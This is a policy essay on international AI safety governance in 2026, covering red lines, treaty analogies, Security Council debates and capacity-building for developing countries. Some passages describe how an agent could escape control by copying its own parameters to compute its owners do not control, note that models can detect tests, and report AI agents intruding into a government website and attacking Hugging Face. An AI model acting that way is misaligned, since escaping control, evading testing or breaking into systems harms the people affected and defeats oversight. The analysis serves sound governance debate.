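Companies and some governments moved a little further in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI safety and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Canada joined too (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The promise resembles one of the campaign's examples, a ban on systems that nobody can immediately switch off. The declaration accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage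 all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call was too weak.

### What would one ban require?

The objection that red lines are too vague is easier to judge if we try to turn one into law. The *Global Call* suggests prohibiting AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It describes this as a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists, but their Beijing wording required human approval *and assistance*, applied to any self-improvement rather than only significant improvements, and also covered the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.

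A company might let an AI system design and train its successor, with a manager approving the whole project at the start. The campaign's wording seems to allow this because a human authorised it, while the Beijing wording seems to forbid it unless people also help with the work. The campaign's version might therefore not stop the kind of automated research that many of the signatories fear most.

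The text also does not specify whether "authorization" must come from a regulator, the developer or any user who clicks a button. It is unclear what the authorization applies to. The ban could cover systems that are able to act without permission, or developers who build self-replicating systems without permission. A licence would help the developer only on the second reading.

"Replicating" also needs a definition. An agent that starts a second copy of itself on the same company's servers to share a task has replicated only trivially. The danger is an agent that obtains its own parameters, finds computing power its owners do not control, and keeps a copy running there. An open-weight model can simply download its parameters, so whether it is "capable" of replicating depends heavily on what access and money it has. A strict ban on the capability could outlaw releasing any open-weight model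 that is good at administering computers.

A tester could put an agent in an isolated copy of the internet, with access to its own parameters and some funds, and measure how often it gets a copy of itself working elsewhere. For self-improvement, the tester could measure how much a system improves its own performance without help. Someone would have to choose the pass mark for each test, and no natural boundary separates significant improvement from ordinary improvement. Passing would also be weak evidence of safety, since models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In the Beijing statement, IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with, for example, rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

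Verification would be hardest between rival states. Inspectors might find a large training run from its chips and electricity use, but copying a finished model uses far less of both. Inspectors would need to see inside laboratories that hold valuable commercial and military secrets. To address this, IDAIS called for privacy-preserving methods that would let an inspector confirm a test result without seeing the model.

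The campaign envisions enforcement through a treaty that sets common rules, national regulators that license systems and fine offenders, and an international body that checks compliance. This arrangement works best when a company knowingly builds a prohibited system. Regulators would still have to decide what to do when a model copies itself despite reasonable precautions, or when an outsider modifies an open-weight model after its release.

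The ban is still possible. Lawmakers routinely turn vague aims into technical standards, and a narrower rule against agents that can sustain themselves on computers outside their owners' control looks workable. But drafting it would take substantial negotiation, which the campaign has left for later. Other red lines are much simpler. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons applies to a few governments and a specific decision, and the American and Chinese presidents accepted that principle in 2024.

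### Do weapons treaties show that it can be done?

The campaigners answer doubts about feasibility by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries negotiated both during the Cold War, so mistrust between Washington and Beijing does not by itself rule out an agreement. The treaties give less reason to expect that an agreement would be enforced.

The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. The chemical convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, all that states had declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of tracking uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and physically measurable. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can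 make. Counting chips could help enforce limits on training, but it would do little about models that already exist.

The older treaties offer a partial answer to the charge of vagueness. The biological convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing every forbidden microbe, so it can cover organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. Negotiators could treat uses of AI in the same way, but capabilities are harder because the same skill may serve both attack and defence. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had turned to a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. A badly drafted cyber red line could have prevented the company from defending itself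 this way.

The timetable is another weak point. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the closest model for a ban with inspections, for more than a decade, and it took another four years to enter into force. The landmine treaty took only about 14 months from launch to signature in 1997, close to the schedule the campaign set itself, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. It can still do a lot of good without them, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the governments with direct authority over most frontier developers.

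The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may be a better guide. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, much as the scientists want to do with AI. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes. A safe form of AI that was about as useful as the dangerous kind would help in the same way, so Bengio's call for research on safe design has a political purpose as well as a technical one.

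### What Bengio asked of the Security Council

Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI in September 2025, according to a UN transcript. He returned on September 23, 2026, for a meeting that *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes as the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

In his speech, Bengio asked for a general rule that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He did not present a list of red lines. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. They would need a licence, as makers of medicines and operators of nuclear plants do, as well as liability insurance, and would have to report all security incidents. He also wanted a common definition of incidents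 and a shared system for reporting them.

Proof of safety before training is the most demanding of these requests. In Venice the scientists had asked for a safety case before deployment, and had suggested that states could also require approval before further training of the most capable models. Nobody can test an untrained model, so a developer would have to argue from smaller models and from the training method. If Bengio is right that nobody knows how to guarantee control of systems more capable than people, no developer could honestly prove such a system safe. His licensing rule would then amount to a pause on the most advanced AI until the science improved. He seems comfortable with that, since he told the Council that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so.

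Insurance would do less. Insurers could price incidents like the one at Hugging Face and charge careless companies more, but they have no data to price a global catastrophe and could not pay for one. In nuclear power, which Bengio cites as a model, governments commonly cap what operators owe after an accident.

Incident reporting has the strongest immediate case. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, three months earlier. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to notify one another of serious ones, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei also proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support,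 such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done, but he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

### How France, China and the United States replied

France had convened the meeting and was the most receptive of the three. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and called for international regulation, nineteen months after the organiser of France's summit had dismissed existential risks as science fiction. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot says that the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic persuaded France to act, and that it would be naive to think governments knew of them all. He calls the meeting the first stage of a regulatory effort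 that will take time but is irreversible. However, the Council only heard briefings, and either the United States or China could veto any binding resolution.

China accepts international governance in principle. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that humans must keep the final decision over military AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel and developing countries to have a bigger say. But he also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, encouraged open-source release and attacked exclusive blocs. In November he repeated the case for the UN and warned against defining national security too broadly, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Beijing's position is compatible with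 the kind of emergency planning proposed in Venice. It is much harder to reconcile with closing markets to countries that fail an audit, or with strict limits on open-weight models. China's general support for governance also does not commit it to letting inspectors into its laboratories.

The United States rejects the whole approach. At the Council's 2025 debate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In June 2026 the administration offered an alternative, a Declaration on AI Opportunity based on partnerships between free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios told the Council in September that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global structures.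 President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

The United States objects to international institutions with authority over AI, which leaves room for direct deals with China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails at a summit earlier in 2026, and in September their governments reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. In November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement from the talks included this. A channel for reporting incidents is a small part of what the scientists proposed in Venice, but it is the part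 that the two governments with the most power over frontier AI have accepted.

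## Should catastrophic risk come before capacity-building for developing countries?

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, and many want international meetings on AI to provide capacity-building, which means help in gaining the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use, build and govern the technology. Their officials rarely dismiss catastrophic risk, but many would spend time and money on other things first. China supports this demand for capacity-building. In July 2026 the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended a conference in Shanghai whose chair called for "giving prominence" to capacity-building in global AI governance, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

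### The case for putting capacity first

Much of the case is about who writes the rules. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can hardly be literally true, since the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, but it is consistent with the advisory body's count.

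Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states "often do not have the opportunity to share perspective" on rules that affect them. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital-law organisation in Nairobi, said that even well-meaning discussions of AI governance take place disproportionately in Geneva, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. An agenda set by a few rich countries will probably reflect what those countries fear.

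Developing countries also lack the basics. About two billion people were still offline in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026). The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's top clusters, according to the Panel's July report, as cited in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, a brief for the think tanks that advise the G20, warns that this gap could prove more disruptive than the older digital divide, partly because closing it takes billions in investment. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance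 of 42 countries and organisations, told the Geneva meeting that people want jobs, health care and schools, and "don't want better AI."

The evidence comes mostly from rich countries. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and a member of the UN Panel, said at the Delhi summit that stories about AI's social effects were all "coming to us from the west", and asked what was happening in India. At the same session, Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, recalled that some of its pandemic advice had suited high-income countries but not low-income ones. Safety rules based on how Californians use chatbots could likewise be unsuitable for poorer countries. Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026) records both speakers' remarks.

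Another argument for putting capacity-building first is that developing countries have little leverage over frontier AI companies. A ministry in Nairobi cannot order OpenAI to stop a training run, but it can train its own engineers. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that two countries held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. If only the United States and China can restrain the developers, other governments may achieve little by having their diplomats work on frontier risk.

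Safety rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Licences, insurance and safety cases are expensive, and a large American laboratory can afford them far more easily than a start-up in Lagos. Scholars at Fudan University expect AI to widen existing gaps if developing countries can only use models that others have trained and have no part in safety assessments or rule-making. They want governance to reflect more than "the concerns of the most advanced players".

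The fear of dependence has some basis. By July 2026 the US administration had restricted access to advanced models and then lifted the restrictions. The episode prompted calls for India to develop its own AI faster.

### How the scientists reply

Bengio accepts much of this. In Delhi he said he was concerned about how AI would unfold for developing countries and wanted to ensure that "everyone is at the table and no one is on the menu", according to Digital Watch. But he and his allies think a country with no frontier companies has more reason to care about catastrophic risk, because it is exposed to the danger but has no say over its source. Russell told another session in Delhi that harms ranging from psychological damage to loss of human control cross borders, so governments have to make sure these harms "don't originate anywhere" (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International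 AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Poorer countries may be more exposed. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). High-income economies outnumber low-income ones by more than three to one, but that explains only a small part of the gap. An intrusion like the OpenAI agent's into an Australian government website might go unnoticed for much longer in a country with no response team.

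Mottley seems to agree that frontier risk is her problem too. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

The scientists' other main reply is that the ability to assess AI is itself a capacity, a point people from developing countries make at least as forcefully. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, told the Geneva meeting that the "lack of oversight capacity" was among the least discussed AI divides. According to Xinhua, Mottley said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, and that a state unable to understand or regulate AI could not protect its people. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in Delhi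 that standards would be only "strong on paper" without the means to enforce them.

UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief that the UN Panel published in November 2026, which reports that AI models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A developer who tests a model only in English could miss such a weakness. The Panel recommends building test sets with native speakers, most of whom live in countries that lack testing institutes. Singapore has already organised a regional exercise in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and elsewhere tested advanced models for local languages and values. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials at Singapore's media development authority, describes the exercise and argues that trustworthy AI "is not a luxury" but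 something a country needs for lasting adoption of the technology.

This reply is sound, but it is a stronger argument for funding testers than for a treaty on superhuman AI. Someone who checks a medical chatbot in Swahili will find dangerous advice and weak safeguards against misuse. They are unlikely to learn whether a future agent could escape its developer's control, because testing for that requires access to the most capable models and a great deal of computing power.

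The scientists' allies are more optimistic than the evidence supports about how much leverage other countries have over AI developers. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, told the Delhi session that countries outside the two AI superpowers could influence developers by pooling resources and using their markets. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now funds AI safety work, added that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries.

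Developing countries together make up a market that matters to AI developers, but a single small country that shuts out an unsafe model immediately loses a useful tool and barely affects the developer's revenue. A company could decline to sell to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, rather than accept Mottley's kill-switch clause. The same clause would be harder to refuse if a whole region asked for it. Developing countries also have many votes in the UN General Assembly, which approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. However, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind the companies.

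The charge that safety rules entrench those already leading in AI is harder to answer. Bengio shares the worry, since concentration of power is one of the three threats he warns about. At an ITU event in 2025, he argued that advanced AI should be managed as a global public good and not left solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The scientists' Venice proposals would also exempt models below the danger thresholds from most requirements. Those models probably include nearly everything that developers in poorer countries now build.

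But calling AI a global public good leaves open who would manage it. Frontier AI also isn't a public good today, since companies keep people from using it by charging for it or refusing to sell it. To make it a public good in the full sense, governments would have to secure access as well as safety, and access is much of what developing countries are asking for. If only the states that host the laboratories managed AI, they could make it safer and still leave everyone else dependent.

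### Where the two aims compete

Catastrophic risk and capacity-building do compete for meeting time. The Geneva Dialogue had two days for four broad themes, and in Paris frontier risk almost disappeared from the agenda after the hosts widened it. A small state may have only one or two officials who follow AI, and they cannot attend a negotiation on red lines and a meeting on computing power at the same time.

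Money is even scarcer. Even the Panel's July report depended on four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation, the Omidyar Network. A government asking a company for cheap access may also hesitate to demand that the company accept liability for its agents.

How much the two aims conflict depends on what a country wants the capacity for. A response team or a testing institute serves both aims directly. Local data and small models for farming or health help development and add little to catastrophic risk. The aims do conflict if a country wants a computing cluster large enough to train a frontier model, because that would add another competitor to the race Bengio wants to slow.

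The most useful investments may well be the ones that conflict least with safety. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN Panel advises countries that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity and that their economy-wide productivity gains are still uncertain. The Panel says that data and the rules for managing it can be reused more widely than anything else a country could pay for, yet attract the least investment.

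Asking every government to adopt the same top priority makes little sense. The United States and China should give priority to catastrophic risk, because only they have direct authority over most frontier developers. A country with neither frontier developers nor an incident response team would do better to build the team first, since it would help against ordinary fraud now and rogue AI agents later. At meetings that include both kinds of country, shared testing and incident reporting are the obvious place to start.

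Developing countries could also back limits on frontier AI in return for funding for capacity-building. Most states made a similar bargain under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving up the right to build nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. But many developing countries feel that the nuclear powers never kept their side of that deal, so it would be wise for them to ask for the funding early.

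### A model that nobody can recall

The two aims are hardest to reconcile for open-weight models. Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant for rural nurses who speak a language that commercial chatbots handle badly. Its engineers could download a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek, collect medical questions and answers in the local language, and rent computing power to train the model further on them. After native speakers had tested the result, the ministry could run it on its own servers. The UN Panel thinks countries can adapt language models in this way at modest cost.

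Because the ministry runs its own copy, patients' data stays in the country, the ministry pays no fee for each question, and no foreign company or government can cut off the service. The ministry can also turn off its copy at any time, which gives it the kill switch that Mottley wants.

Now suppose that, six months later, researchers discover that the original model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, it could block those requests for every user within hours. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep the dangerous one or train away whatever safeguards it had. Open release therefore gives each country more control over its own AI but makes it harder to control how AI is used elsewhere.

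A sensible rule would depend on what the model can do. The nurses need a model with good medical knowledge in their own language, not one that can break into computers or design a virus. Developers could let anyone download a model unless tests showed it had a dangerous ability, in which case they would offer it only through servers they control. The ministry would lose very little under this rule today. It might lose more over time, because medical knowledge overlaps with dangerous biological knowledge, and if general models keep improving, more of them will cross any fixed threshold. Developing countries could then be left with ageing open models, or with rented ones that someone else can switch off.

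Neither side has fully addressed the conflict between open release and safety. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), a speech in Shanghai, Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and asked for safety standards that cross borders, but he did not explain what should happen when an open model fails to meet them. The Fudan University scholars come closer, writing that open models help the Global South but need stronger safeguards. Bengio would be better placed to ask developing countries to accept limits on open release if he could also guarantee them affordable access to the models they would have to rent.

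### What three meetings produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that 86 countries signed its declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no concrete commitment to regulate it. They also agreed that humanity should share the benefits of AI, and listed several voluntary initiatives that did not require any government to provide funding.

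The smaller sessions produced more specific promises. Singapore offered to host another scientific exchange on AI safety, and the Southeast Asian countries planned to develop regional safety benchmarks, which would serve both aims.

The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July had far wider participation. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, Guterres set out four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Speakers wanted developing countries to get help evaluating AI, setting standards for buying it and reporting incidents. But governments did not agree on any red lines. The most concrete result was a coalition of states and UN agencies to protect children's rights, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*.

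Funding for capacity-building was still at the planning stage. Eleven days after the Dialogue opened, Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon make recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries. He also said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on capacity-building. The Fudan University scholars say several questions need early study, including how the fund would raise and manage its money.

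The summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23 did the most to join the two agendas. Mottley and Guterres hosted it as a summit on AI safety, with a separate roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. The participants issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said the participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the Call itself committed no money, and the Global Fund was still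 only a proposal.

These outcomes don't fit well with the idea that attention to catastrophic risk keeps capacity-building from getting funded. In Delhi, governments gave frontier risk little space and still did not commit to paying for capacity-building. In Bridgetown, safety was the main subject, and participants made a fairly specific proposal for sharing computing power. Three meetings are limited evidence, but they suggest that the main obstacle is governments' reluctance to commit money or bind themselves to anything.

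In Bridgetown, Guterres also asked governments to develop a multilateral AI risk-management framework within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could adopt them. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said, but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

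That makes it much weaker than what Bengio requested from the Security Council, since it would not require any company to get a licence or stop a training run. It may suit developing countries better, because it treats their ability to test AI as part of safety from the start. However, the support it promises will depend on donors, and poor countries could be left with standards they cannot afford to apply. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway through the year Guterres gave them.
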